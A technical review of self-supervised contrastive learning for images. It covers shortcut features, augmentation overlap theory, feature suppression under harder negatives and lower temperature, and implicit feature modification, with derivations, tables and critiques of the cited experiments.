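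Learning a feature faster doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps it. Xue and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with a supervised contrastive loss that grouped the 100 classes into 20 broader ones. Accuracy on the 100 classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell, while accuracy on the broader classes kept rising. This loss rewards merging the smaller classes, so the same may not happen in SimCLR, but the result is a reason for caution about a theorem that covers only one training step.

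### Overlap between images of one class

Explanations based on shortcuts don't account for why an encoder places photographs of dogs near each other. An encoder could ignore every easy cue and still place each photograph at an arbitrary point. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, use this case to show that alignment and uniformity are not enough for good classification. Suppose that all views of one image share a point, and that the points for different images lie at random on the sphere. With enough images, the alignment and uniformity terms of the loss both reach their minimum, yet a classifier trained on these representations does little better than guessing.

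Augmentation can prevent this if it makes views of different images nearly the same. For example, crops of two cars may both show little except a tyre. The encoder has to place each tyre crop near the other views of its own car, and because the two crops look nearly the same, the cars end up close together. Two cars without a similar view can still end up close through a chain of other cars, each with a view similar to one of the next.

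Zhang and colleagues describe these connections with a graph. Each image is a point in the graph, and a line joins two images if augmentation can turn them into the same view. Their main theorem assumes that the lines connect all the images within each class, directly or through others. It then limits the loss of a simple classifier that compares each embedding with the average embedding of each class:

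$$L_{\text{class}} \le L_{\text{contrastive}} + 2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{\alpha} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}}$$

The scale of both losses is independent of the number of classes or negatives. D is the greatest distance in the graph, counted in lines, between two images of the same class, and ε is the largest distance between the embeddings of two partner views. M is the number of negatives, and α is an upper bound on the chance that the two views of an image belong to different classes. Stronger augmentation adds lines, which lowers D, but it can also raise α.

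The bound is loose. If 1% of pairs mix classes, the term 4√α is 0.4, which is large for a classification loss that lies between −2 and 2. The bound is more useful for showing which factors help or hurt than for predicting accuracy.

Augmentation that is too strong pulls the representations of different classes together. A crop that shows only a wheel could come from a car or a truck, and matching it with other views of both brings cars and trucks closer. Zhang and colleagues study this in a model where each class surrounds a centre and augmentation moves an image by up to a distance r. When r is very small, every image is isolated. As r grows, images in the same class become connected until each class forms one group. Once r reaches half the distance between two class centres, views from those classes can coincide.

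They tested this with two artificial classes on a sphere. As augmentation got stronger, accuracy rose and then fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The data contained no planted shortcut, so overlap can apparently help without one.

They also trained encoders on CIFAR-10 with crops of different sizes. To estimate the graph, they made 20 views of each image and joined two images if their closest views had very similar representations.

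| Share of the image in each crop | Accuracy (%) | Connections between images |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | 25 | Very few |
| 8–100% | 75 | 96.4% within a class |
| 1–3% | 29 | 87.6% between classes |

With ten equally common classes, about 90% of random pairs would come from different classes, so the connections produced by tiny crops were nearly random. However, Zhang and colleagues measured similarity with an already trained encoder, which tends to place images of the same class together and may therefore exaggerate the connections within classes. The InfoMin principle would also predict the fall in accuracy, since a crop of 1–3% often misses the object.

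### Bounds that measure distances between views

Cui and colleagues object that two real photographs are unlikely to produce exactly the same view. They use two distances between embeddings instead of a yes-or-no test of whether images share a view. The first is the distance from a view of one image to the nearest view of another image of the same class. The second is the largest distance between two views of one image. Their bound on the later classification loss grows with both. Stronger augmentation usually reduces the first distance and increases the second, so an intermediate strength should be best.

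Cui and colleagues explain the effect of cropping by dividing images into parts, such as the wheels and windscreen of a car. A small crop is more likely to show only one part, so it resembles a crop of the same part from another car. Colour distortion can then bring the colours of the two crops closer. If a crop shows several parts, colour distortion can't do this for all of them. Cui and colleagues suggest this is partly why, in the SimCLR paper, colour distortion worked so much better after cropping than alone.

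This offers an alternative to the colour-histogram argument, but one step in the derivation is doubtful. The step chooses the best brightness factor separately for each pixel, whereas the described augmentation applies one factor to a whole colour channel. The step would be exact only for a crop of uniform colour.

The bound also gives little information about actual error rates, because it divides by the probability that none of the negatives shares the image's class. In Cui and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, each view in a batch of 1,024 images has 2,046 negatives, so this probability is about 0.99²⁰⁴⁶, or roughly one in a billion. They took this part of the bound from earlier work for simplicity and note that other versions could replace it.

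Their measurements are more informative. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, they varied the size of the crops and the probability of colour jitter. Both distances changed in the predicted directions, in the pixels and in the trained embeddings. The settings with the smallest sum of the two distances gave the highest linear evaluation accuracy. But these settings might also have weakened colour as a shortcut, and they did not measure that.

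### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The restricted viewmaker control is close to a direct test, but it may have changed the photograph as well as the overlay. The random numbers in Chen, Luo and Li's RandBit dataset would allow a cleaner comparison, because they are in separate channels and don't alter the photograph.

Suppose that researchers give each CIFAR-10 photograph a random 20-bit number and use the same crops and colour changes throughout. If both views always carry the photograph's own number, the encoder should learn almost nothing about objects, since fewer than 15 bits were enough to make it ignore the photographs. The researchers could then make the number unreliable in two ways:

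- **Private numbers:** each photograph has four numbers that no other photograph uses, and each view receives one of them at random. The two views carry the same number a quarter of the time.
- **Borrowed numbers:** both views carry the photograph's own number a quarter of the time. Otherwise, one view carries the number of another photograph, chosen at random.

The views agree equally often in both versions, but two photographs can produce the same view only with borrowing, because each private number belongs to only one photograph. After training, linear readouts would test what the encoder had learned about the objects and the numbers.

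| Explanation | Object accuracy with private numbers | Object accuracy with borrowed numbers | Can a readout recover the number once object accuracy has risen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Rises | Rises | No |
| Unreliable shortcut | Rises | Rises | Yes |
| Overlap | Stays low | Rises | Either is possible |

Varying how often the numbers agree would show whether object accuracy starts to rise before the number disappears. The readouts should cover the layers before and after the projection head, since the number could disappear from one and remain in the other.

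The network might also memorise which four private numbers belong together, which would make them a reliable shortcut again. Researchers could check this by replacing the photographs with blank images and testing whether the network still matches different numbers from the same set. If it can't, and borrowed numbers raise object accuracy more than private ones do, the difference in accuracy would be an estimate of how much overlap adds.

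## Does a harder training task teach more features, or only different ones?

Strong colour distortion makes matching harder by changing the views of an image. Robinson and colleagues made it harder in two other ways. They lowered the temperature, which gives more weight to the most similar negatives, and they used a sampling method that favours similar negatives. They then measured how well each encoder represented features chosen in advance. As the task got harder, the encoders represented shape and texture better and colour worse.

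The experiments didn't vary the strength of augmentation. On the main dataset, they even left out colour jitter and conversion to grey, to avoid corrupting the colours they were meant to measure. The results therefore apply to strong augmentation only by analogy.

### Suppressing and distinguishing a feature

In Robinson and colleagues' theory, a function g generates each input x = g(z) from a list z of hidden features, such as an object's colour, shape and texture. The features vary independently, and different lists always give different inputs. The encoder f maps each input to a point on the unit sphere.

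Take a set S of these features, such as colour alone, and hold it at one value z^S while the other features vary. The embeddings of the resulting inputs have some distribution over the sphere, written μ(· | z^S). For colour, there is one distribution for red images, another for blue images, and so on. The encoder suppresses S if all these distributions are the same:

$$\mu(\cdot \mid z^S) = \mu(\cdot \mid \bar z^S) \quad \text{for every two values } z^S \text{ and } \bar z^S$$

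It distinguishes S if, for every two different values, the distributions have disjoint support, meaning that they occupy separate regions of the sphere.

When an encoder suppresses colour, red and blue images are equally likely to land in any given part of the sphere, so no classifier can predict the colour from the embedding better than chance. When an encoder distinguishes colour, some classifier can always identify it, but a linear one may fail because the red and blue regions can be tangled together. Many encoders neither suppress nor distinguish colour. Their red and blue images partly overlap, so a classifier does better than chance but still makes mistakes.

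An encoder can suppress a feature that still affects the embedding. Suppose that colour and shape are both angles, spread evenly around a circle, and that the encoder outputs their sum. The sums for images of any one colour spread evenly around the circle, so the encoder suppresses colour. It suppresses shape for the same reason. Yet changing an image's colour still moves its embedding.

### Lowest-loss encoders that leave out a feature

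According to Proposition 1 of the paper, an encoder can suppress any given feature and still reach the lowest possible InfoNCE loss when the number of negatives is unlimited. In that limit, the loss splits into an alignment term and a uniformity term.

The proposition assumes that each feature is itself a point on a sphere of the same dimension as the one that holds the embeddings, and that its values spread evenly over that sphere. The proof then constructs one encoder for each feature. The encoder for feature k works out which input a view came from and outputs that input's value of feature k:

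$$f_k\big(a(g(z))\big) = z^k \quad \text{for every augmentation } a$$

Each of these encoders gives both views of an input the same output, so alignment is perfect, and spreads its outputs evenly over the sphere, so uniformity is perfect too. Each therefore has the lowest possible loss. The colour encoder distinguishes colour, since every colour has its own point, and suppresses shape, since shape varies independently of colour. The shape encoder does the reverse.

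Suppression is therefore not always a sign of unfinished training. Xue and colleagues note that earlier work found local minima of the InfoNCE loss at which encoders suppress features, and attributed this to a failure to minimise the loss. Proposition 1 shows that suppression can remain even at the global minimum. It doesn't predict which of the many lowest-loss encoders training will find, a question Xue and colleagues later addressed with their analysis of small weights.

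The most important assumption about augmentation is that two different inputs never produce the same view. That is, a(x) ≠ a′(x′) for any augmentations a and a′ whenever x ≠ x′. Each view therefore comes from only one input, so every feature of that input can in principle be recovered from the view.

Strong augmentation can break this assumption. If the program converts a red star and a green star of equal brightness to grey, the two can give the same view, and no encoder can output the right colour for both. An encoder whose output depended on colour would place some partner views apart, so its alignment would be imperfect. Proposition 1 therefore covers shortcuts that augmentation leaves intact, such as the random bits in Chen, Luo and Li's RandBit images, but not features that augmentation destroys. It also excludes the case Zhang and colleagues rely on, where different images of the same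 class share a view.

The proof also assumes that features are independent and evenly spread, but in real photographs they are seldom either. It allows any mathematical function as an encoder, including many that no practical network could learn.

### Images with known features

Robinson and colleagues tested real encoders on Trifeature, a dataset built for a study of supervised networks, *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020). Each image shows one of ten shapes with one of ten textures in one of ten colours, such as a purple star with zigzags. The 100,000 images include 100 versions of each combination, which differ in the position of the shape and in the angles of the shape and its texture.

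Robinson and colleagues used Trifeature images of 128 by 128 pixels and set aside a random tenth for testing. *SynCo* (2026), a study of learning from paired inputs, also uses Trifeature but keeps 200 of the 1,000 combinations for evaluation. This is a stricter test because the test images show familiar colours, shapes and textures in combinations that were absent from training.

Hermann and Lampinen's experiments suggest why colour might act as a shortcut. A linear classifier could decode colour perfectly from late layers of two standard networks before any training. Shape was harder to decode, and texture was hardest. Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on labels that two features each predicted perfectly. The networks always represented the feature that had been easier to decode before training much better than the other, so they represented colour better than shape, and shape better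 than texture. The other feature was sometimes harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network.

A network can also rely on an easy feature that is less reliable than a harder one. In a separate experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a small network strings of 32 bits. A single linear layer could extract a cue from the first half, but extracting the cue in the second half required comparing bits with one another. The network still relied on the easier cue when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time and the harder cue agreed 90% of the time. Nonlinear classifiers couldn't recover the harder cue much better than linear ones, so the weakness of linear readouts doesn't explain this result.

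STL-digits, Robinson and colleagues' second dataset, resembles DigitOnImageNet. They divided each STL-10 photograph into a grid of nine squares and placed a copy of the same handwritten digit in the centre of each square. The digit's bright pixels cover the photograph, and its dark pixels are transparent. They measured two features, the digit and the class of the photographed object, each with ten values.

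### Lower loss and worse readouts

Robinson and colleagues used SimCLR with a ResNet-18 to train 33 encoders on Trifeature and seven on STL-digits, varying the difficulty of the task. They then compared each encoder's InfoNCE loss with the error of a linear readout for each feature.

Robinson and colleagues argue that the link Wang and Isola reported between lower contrastive loss and better representations depends on the feature, because an encoder can lower its loss by relying on a shortcut. On Trifeature, lower loss was associated with lower error on colour but higher error on shape and texture. On STL-digits, it was associated with lower error on the digits but higher error on the objects.

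The correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Losses at different temperatures aren't comparable, so Robinson and colleagues computed all of them at τ = 0.5, whatever temperature they had used in training. Encoders trained at 0.5 with ordinary negatives had minimised exactly this loss, while those trained at a much lower temperature or with harder negatives had minimised a different one and would probably have a higher loss on this measure regardless of their features. The encoders trained on the easier task also represented colour best. The correlations could therefore mostly reflect the training settings, and they don't show that a single encoder gets worse at recognising shapes as training lowers its own loss.

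### What temperature and hard negatives changed

Sorting the same encoders by how hard their training task was gives more direct evidence. Robinson and colleagues varied the temperature from close to zero up to 0.5. In other runs they used hard-negative sampling, which *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning* (2023) describes as aiming to produce negatives whose representations are more closely aligned with that of the given view. Their version uses importance sampling, which in effect gives similar negatives more weight. A parameter β, varied from 0 to 1, controls how strongly it favours them.

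Encoders trained with a high temperature or a low β represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Lowering the temperature or raising β led them to represent shape and texture well, but colour somewhat less well. Plots from Robinson and colleagues show accuracy across the temperatures ranging from roughly 70% to 100% for colour, 20% to 80% for shape, and 40% to 100% for texture. With hard-negative sampling, shape accuracy stayed below about 50%.

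Guessing among ten colours gives 10% accuracy, and every setting stayed above that, so none suppressed colour in the formal sense. With the harder task, two features improved and only colour declined, by less than shape gained. "Only different features" is a little too harsh a description of that result. But neither method improved all three features, and someone who needed colour would have been better off with the easier task.

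Small differences in colour accuracy deserve little weight. Colour readouts varied a lot during training, and even an untrained encoder scores highly.

On STL-digits, a harder task also improved object recognition and made digit recognition worse. With the easiest settings, a linear classifier recognised the objects less well after the encoder was trained than before, so training had made some existing information about the objects harder to extract. Robinson and colleagues trained only one encoder per setting on this dataset because results varied less than on Trifeature.

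Both methods work by giving more weight to similar negatives, so they are not independent tests of difficulty. The shared direction of their effect on the features is therefore less surprising than it would be for unrelated methods.

Hermann and Lampinen found shape easier to decode than texture, but in Robinson and colleagues' encoders texture always did better than shape. Robinson and colleagues cite the known bias of convolutional networks toward texture. Cropping probably also contributes. Hermann and Lampinen didn't crop their images, and they drew the textures so that a patch of at most 10 by 10 pixels is enough to identify one. A crop from inside a star would therefore still show its texture and colour but not its shape. Robinson and colleagues used SimCLR's crops in both training and linear evaluation, which made shape a less reliable feature at both stages.

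### Why the harder task favours other features

A simple calculation shows how temperature changes the incentive to learn features other than colour. The Trifeature encoders were trained on batches of 512 images, so each view has 1,022 negatives, about 102 of which share its colour. Suppose an encoder records only colour, giving each of the ten colours one point on the sphere and placing the points as far apart as possible. The table compares its loss with the losses of two other encoders. One gives every view the same embedding. The other gives both views of an image the same embedding and places different images at right angles.

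| What the encoder records | Loss at τ = 0.5 | Loss at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Colour only | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Every image separately | 4.9 | 0.0 |

At a temperature of τ = 0.5, colour alone provides about 80% of the possible reduction in the loss, so learning shapes can add little. At τ = 0.05, colour provides only a third. Lowering the temperature also increases the share of the total push on the encoder that comes from negatives of the same colour, from about half to nearly all, and colour can't help to separate those negatives.

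Proposition 2 describes the extreme version of this situation, in which all the negatives share a set of features S with the positive pair. For example, every image in one comparison might be red and every image in the next one blue. The alignment term of the loss stays the same, and the uniformity term becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x^+}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\Big[ e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau} \,\Big|\, z^S_- = z^S_+ \Big]$$

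where the condition after the bar requires the negative to have the same values of S as the view x⁺. Under the same assumptions as Proposition 1, every encoder that minimises this loss suppresses S.

The proof fixes one value of S at a time. If S is colour, the loss among red images is an ordinary contrastive loss, which is lowest when their embeddings spread evenly over the whole sphere. The same holds for blue images, so at the minimum red and blue images have exactly the same distribution over the sphere, which is the definition of suppressing colour. Keeping the two colours in separate regions would leave each less room to spread and raise the loss. To spread images of the same colour over the whole sphere, the encoder has to use features outside S, such as shape or texture.

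Proposition 2 accounts for the trade-off on Trifeature. An encoder learns colour early because colour is easy, so its hardest negatives are then mostly images of the same colour as the anchor. A low temperature or a high β concentrates training on these negatives, so the encoder has to learn shape and texture, and training rewards it less for separating colours. This explanation fits the results, but the proposition is about the extreme case and doesn't predict how much colour information an encoder will lose at τ = 0.05.

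The trade-off should also be milder in the experiments than in Proposition 2, which keeps S fixed throughout training. In practice, which negatives are hard depends on what the encoder has learned so far. If the encoder lost colour altogether and relied on shape, the hardest negatives would be images with similar shapes in many colours, and colour would become useful again. The encoder should therefore settle on a balance among several features rather than exchange one for another completely, which is consistent with accuracy on colour staying well above chance.

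### Harder negatives and stronger augmentation

Stronger augmentation and harder negatives both make a feature less useful for matching, but they affect different parts of the loss. Colour distortion gives the two views of an image different colours, so an encoder that records colour places them further apart, which worsens alignment. Using harder negatives leaves the positive pair unchanged but gives more weight to negatives of the same colour. An encoder that keeps colours apart then has less room to spread those images out, which worsens uniformity.

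Augmentation and hard negatives also differ in which features they target. A person chooses which features an augmentation will disturb, and can leave alone the ones a later task needs. Hard negatives discourage the encoder from using whatever features it currently relies on, whether or not they are shortcuts. This can help when nobody has identified the shortcut, but it can also weaken a useful feature, as it did with colour here.

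Hard negatives also require other images that share the shortcut. In a Trifeature batch, about 51 other images have the same colour as a given image. In a RandBit batch with 15 random bits, almost no image shares its number with another, so giving more weight to similar negatives can have little effect. This would explain why Chen, Luo and Li found that a lower temperature helped only slightly on that dataset.

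Temperature may also have less effect on other kinds of data. *Learning by Shifting* (2026) trained contrastive encoders on time series, with overlapping stretches of a series as the two views. Across six large datasets, temperatures of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 changed linear evaluation accuracy by less than 0.5 percentage points. The overlap between the views mattered more. Accuracy fell as the overlap rose above a quarter, most sharply at three quarters, when the views were nearly identical. But linear evaluation on a dataset's standard labels can miss the kind of exchange seen on Trifeature, because an encoder could lose one feature and gain another with no change in accuracy if either was enough to predict the labels.

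A harder task can also harm the representation without teaching it anything. *Difficult Examples Hurt Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that difficult examples can worsen linear evaluation performance. It proposes lowering the temperature only for pairs of difficult examples, which in its model scales their similarity down to match that of easy pairs. The Trifeature experiments instead used a single low temperature for all pairs.

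Robinson and colleagues drew a different correction from Proposition 2. The encoder loses colour when training concentrates on comparisons where colour does not help, so they kept the ordinary comparisons and added harder versions. Their method, implicit feature modification, creates these by shifting the embeddings.

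## How does implicit feature modification work, and how well?

Implicit feature modification (IFM) is meant to teach an encoder more about shape and texture without making it worse at colour. Each training step computes the ordinary contrastive loss, shifts the embeddings to make the same comparison harder, and computes the loss again. The encoder trains on the average of the two losses. Robinson and colleagues intend the shift to remove whatever features the encoder currently relies on, so nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance. The encoder should then have to find other features, while the ordinary loss preserves what it has already learned.

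### The worst shift

Call the view whose partner the encoder has to find the anchor. Its embedding is v, the partner's is v⁺, and the negatives' are v₁⁻ to vₘ⁻, all of length 1. An imaginary adversary may move the partner and each negative by a distance of up to ε, the budget, in any direction. It chooses the moves that raise the InfoNCE loss ℓ the most:

$$\ell_\varepsilon = \max_{\lVert\delta^+\rVert \le \varepsilon,\ \lVert\delta_i^-\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ \ell\big(v,\ v^+ + \delta^+,\ \{v_i^- + \delta_i^-\}\big)$$

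Problems of this kind usually require a search in many small steps. Here the gradients give the answer directly. Let p be the probability that the loss assigns to the correct partner, and qᵢ the probability that it assigns to negative i. Then

$$\nabla_{v^+}\ell = -\frac{1-p}{\tau}\,v, \qquad \nabla_{v_i^-}\ell = \frac{q_i}{\tau}\,v$$

Both gradients lie along the anchor v, wherever the other embeddings are. This is because the loss depends on the partner and the negatives only through their dot products with v, and a sideways move doesn't change a dot product. The adversary therefore moves the partner directly away from the anchor, to v⁺ − εv, and each negative directly towards it, to vᵢ⁻ + εv. Since v has length 1, the positive similarity s⁺ falls by exactly ε and each negative similarity sᵢ⁻ rises by exactly ε:

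$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{(s_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

The program never has to construct the shifted embeddings. It only adds ε to some similarities that it has already computed and subtracts ε from others, which takes two lines of code and almost no extra time. The full objective is

$$\min_f \ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathcal{L}(f) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon(f)\big)$$

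where 𝓛 and 𝓛_ε are the averages of the ordinary and perturbed losses over the data. In most of the experiments α is 1, which makes the objective a plain average.

Suppose the positive pair has similarity 0.9, the two negatives have similarities 0.2 and 0.1, the temperature is 0.2, and ε is 0.1. The table shows both losses.

| | Ordinary | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive similarity | 0.9 | 0.8 |
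| Negative similarities | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| Probability of the partner | 95.4% | 88.3% |
| Loss | 0.047 | 0.124 |

The average of the two losses is 0.086. The encoder had nearly finished with this comparison, and the shift gives it more to do.

The shifted embeddings no longer have length 1, so Robinson and colleagues also tried two versions that restore it. One rescales the embeddings after the shift, which in the example would leave the positive similarity at 0.88 instead of 0.8. The other shifts the embeddings before scaling them, so the worst move has no exact formula. Neither was clearly better than standard IFM. On CIFAR-100, linear evaluation accuracy was 69.0% for MoCo-v2 (an improved version of momentum contrast), 70.3% with standard IFM, and 70.1% and 70.2% with the two variants.

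### Does the shift remove features?

Robinson and colleagues illustrated the shift using a MoCo-v2 encoder trained on ImageNet. They shifted some embeddings and looked up the photograph whose embedding was nearest to each result. As they moved the partner of a car photograph away from the anchor, the nearest photograph was first a different car with a similar pose and colour, then one with another pose and colour, and finally another type of vehicle. When they moved a negative towards the anchor, the nearest photograph came to match the anchor's pose and colour.

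These pictures illustrate the method, but they are weak evidence that it removes particular features. Adding enough of the anchor's embedding to any vector will move it close to photographs that resemble the anchor. Robinson and colleagues also acknowledge that the method gives no direct way to tell which features a shift has removed.

The formula suggests a more modest description. The definition allows a different budget for each embedding, but all the experiments use one value of ε. In that case, multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(ε/τ) gives

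$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{s_i^-/\tau}}$$

Every negative term grows by the same factor, e^(2ε/τ), about 2.72 in the example. The loss is the same as if the batch contained 2.72 copies of each negative. The nearer negative accounts for 62% of the total push against negatives both before and after the shift. A lower temperature would increase that share.

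If the anchor is a red star, for example, and one negative is red and the other blue, the shift brings both negatives closer to the anchor by the same amount, so colour still separates the two negatives as well as before. The shift removes some similarity regardless of which feature produced it, so the encoder can compensate by separating images further on the features it already uses, if there is room on the sphere.

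For a single anchor, the two losses even push the embeddings in the same direction. The perturbed gradient is the ordinary one multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1-\big(1-e^{-2\varepsilon/\tau}\big)\,p}$$

*Understanding Contrastive Learning Through the Lens of Margins* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2023) derives this factor for a margin, a fixed amount subtracted from the positive similarity before computing the loss. The paper doesn't discuss IFM, but IFM with budget ε has the same form as a margin of 2ε.

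The factor is close to 1 when the encoder gives the partner a probability near 0, and it approaches e^(2ε/τ) as that probability approaches 1. IFM therefore increases the relative weight of anchors that the encoder already matches easily. Suppose that one photograph has unusual colours and a partner probability of 95%, while another has common colours and a probability of 30%. With the settings of the example, the ordinary loss gives the first photograph one fourteenth of the second's weight, and the perturbed loss gives it one seventh.

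Implicit feature modification could help against shortcuts. Once the model can solve a comparison by colour, the ordinary loss nearly stops training on it, while the perturbed loss continues to some extent. This would delay the saturation that Chen, Luo and Li described. But the gradient from that comparison doesn't favour learning shape over matching colour even better.

The same algebra limits what the method can guarantee. For each anchor,

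$$\ell_\varepsilon = \log\big(1 + e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}(e^{\ell} - 1)\big)$$

so the perturbed loss rises and falls with the ordinary one. An encoder that achieves the lowest possible ordinary loss on every comparison also achieves the lowest perturbed loss. With an unlimited number of negatives, the two losses differ only by the constant 2ε/τ. Robinson and colleagues' own Proposition 1 therefore applies to IFM as well: encoders that leave out a feature entirely can still be optimal. Any benefit has to come from the course of training.

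### Trifeature and STL-digits

The most direct test of IFM uses images with known features. Robinson and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders on Trifeature for 200 epochs at temperatures of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, with and without IFM, and averaged the results over three runs. They fixed ε at 0.1 without tuning it. At every temperature, IFM improved the linear readouts of colour, shape and texture simultaneously, which neither a lower temperature nor harder negatives had done.

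On STL-digits with α = 0.5, IFM improved recognition of the photographed objects only slightly. Unlike the harder tasks, it did not harm recognition of the digits.

The Trifeature result is what one would want from a remedy for suppression, but the formula only partly explains it. The table shows how much the perturbed loss would change the gradient for a hypothetical encoder, with ε at 0.1 and 1,022 negatives per anchor as before. This encoder matches both views of an image perfectly and places all other images at right angles to it.

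| Temperature | Factor on each negative | Probability of the partner | Perturbed gradient relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7% | 1.002 |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 13% | 1.09 |
| 0.05 | 55 | Nearly 100% | 55 |

At a temperature of 0.05, IFM greatly changes the training. At 0.5, it changes almost nothing. Even this very good encoder gives the partner a probability below 1%, so the perturbed loss is nearly the ordinary loss plus a constant. The difference would be even smaller for an encoder that is worse at matching. Training with IFM at 0.5 should therefore give almost the same encoder as training without it. The reported improvement at that temperature could be variation between runs, since colour readouts in particular were noisy, or come from a training detail that the formula doesn't include.

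Researchers could check this with little effort by using a much larger ε at τ = 0.5, or by keeping 2ε/τ constant across temperatures. If the gains still didn't follow the size of the gradient change, something else would have to be producing them.

### Object recognition

Robinson and colleagues next tested whether IFM helps on ordinary photographs. They trained ResNet-50 encoders on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and TinyImageNet with SimCLR and MoCo-v2, and tried budgets of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Every budget improved linear evaluation accuracy on every dataset with both methods, though the gains were usually small. With MoCo-v2 and the best budget, accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4% on CIFAR-10, from 92.4% to 92.9% on STL-10 and from 69.0% to 70.3% on CIFAR-100.

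On 100 classes from ImageNet, they averaged five runs:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 80.4 | 0.11 |
| IFM, ε = 0.05 | 81.1 | 0.02 |
| IFM, ε = 0.1 | 80.9 | 0.25 |
| IFM, ε = 0.2 | 80.7 | 0.13 |

The smallest budget gained the most, 0.7 points (the paper's text gives 0.9). That is more than variation between runs would easily explain, but the gain shrank as the budget grew.

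These experiments kept the standard augmentations, including colour distortion, and even the Trifeature encoders were trained on random crops. The results therefore show what IFM adds to augmentation, but not whether it could replace colour distortion, which would be the natural test of a general remedy for shortcuts.

The results also don't match the formula well. The MoCo-v2 runs on the four smaller datasets used a temperature of 0.1 and 4,096 or 8,192 stored negatives. With 4,096 negatives and ε at 0.1, the perturbed gradient for a well-matched anchor can be nearly four times the ordinary one, so a real effect is plausible. The SimCLR runs used a temperature of 0.5 and 510 negatives, so the two gradients differ by less than 1% even at the largest ε. The ImageNet runs used a temperature of 0.2. If they also used MoCo's usual store of 65,536 negatives, the difference was smaller still. The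 gains in the SimCLR and ImageNet runs are therefore hard to attribute to the shift.

Training on the perturbed loss alone gave an average accuracy of 76.0% over the eight combinations of dataset and method, compared with 75.9% for the ordinary loss. The combined loss did better than either. Robinson and colleagues take this as a sign that encoders learn complementary features from the two losses. They may be right, but average accuracy doesn't measure which features an encoder has learned. The gradients suggest that the combined loss may instead be an intermediate weighting of the same comparisons. Measuring colour, shape and texture separately in Trifeature encoders trained on the perturbed loss alone would distinguish the two explanations. If the shift removed the features in use, those encoders should represent colour worse and the other features better.

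### Lung scans

Medical images are a useful test because they differ so much from photographs of objects. Robinson and colleagues used chest CT scans of 9,180 people from COPDGene, a study of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They added IFM to an existing variant of MoCo-v2 that accounts for each patch's position in the body, then predicted five medical outcomes from the frozen representation.

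Two of the outcomes measure breathing. One is the volume of air a person can force out in one second, and the other is that volume as a share of the whole breath. For these, the table gives R-squared, the share of the variation between people that the prediction explains. The other three outcomes are graded scores, two for types of emphysema (damage to the air sacs) and one for breathlessness. For these, the table gives accuracy in per cent. A prediction of the first emphysema score counts as correct if it is within one grade of the actual score.

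| Outcome | Ordinary loss | Perturbed loss alone, ε = 0.1 | IFM, ε = 0.1 | IFM, ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air in one second (R-squared) | 0.566 | 0.591 | 0.615 | 0.583 |
| Share of the whole breath (R-squared) | 0.661 | 0.681 | 0.691 | 0.675 |
| Centrilobular emphysema, within one grade (%) | 81.8 | 81.9 | 80.6 | 82.9 |
| Paraseptal emphysema (%) | 55.7 | 55.6 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| Breathlessness (%) | 50.4 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 50.3 |

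Both breathing measures improved with every budget, and the gain of 0.049 on the first is several times the standard deviation across the five data splits. The results for the graded scores are less convincing, because most of the changes are about as large as the standard deviations and the best budget differs from one score to another. Robinson and colleagues' statement that IFM improves all the predictions is true only if one chooses the best of four budgets for each outcome. They also note that some of the improvements are not statistically significant.

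On these scans, the perturbed loss predicted the two breathing measures clearly better than the ordinary loss did, even without the ordinary half of the objective, so the near-tie on object photographs doesn't hold for every kind of data. But nobody had identified a shortcut in the scans, so the better prediction of lung function may have nothing to do with suppression.

### Visible features and pixel patterns

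A classifier can use pixel patterns that people can't see. These patterns often predict the label well, but researchers call them non-robust features because they are easy to disturb. Robinson and colleagues tested whether IFM's gains came from non-robust features or from features that people would recognise.

They first trained a linear classifier on the frozen encoder. For each training image, they picked a random wrong label and made tiny changes to the pixels until the classifier gave that label. A photograph of a dog might still look like a dog to a person, but the classifier would label it a ship. They then trained new linear classifiers on two versions of these images. In the first, the altered photograph kept the label "dog", so the new classifier had to rely on visible content, since the pixel patterns matched random classes. In the second, the photograph was labeled "ship", so only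 the pixel patterns predicted the label. They tested both new classifiers on ordinary images.

Across four datasets, IFM encoders did better than SimCLR encoders when the classifiers were trained on the first version. When the classifiers were trained on the second version, IFM encoders averaged 55.5% and SimCLR encoders 56.7%. Robinson and colleagues conclude that IFM improves the representation of robust features and hardly affects the others.

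The comparison is informative about the kind of feature, but each encoder's classifiers learned from a different set of altered images, because the changes to the pixels depend on the encoder under attack. An encoder that needs larger changes before its classifier gives the wrong label would also get a different mixture of visible and invisible evidence.

### Attacks on pixels and learned negatives

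Most other contrastive methods that use an adversary change the input. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (ACL) adjusts the pixels of each image in several gradient steps to raise the loss, and every step needs another pass through the network. In Robinson and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ACL used twice as much memory as IFM and took six times as long per epoch.

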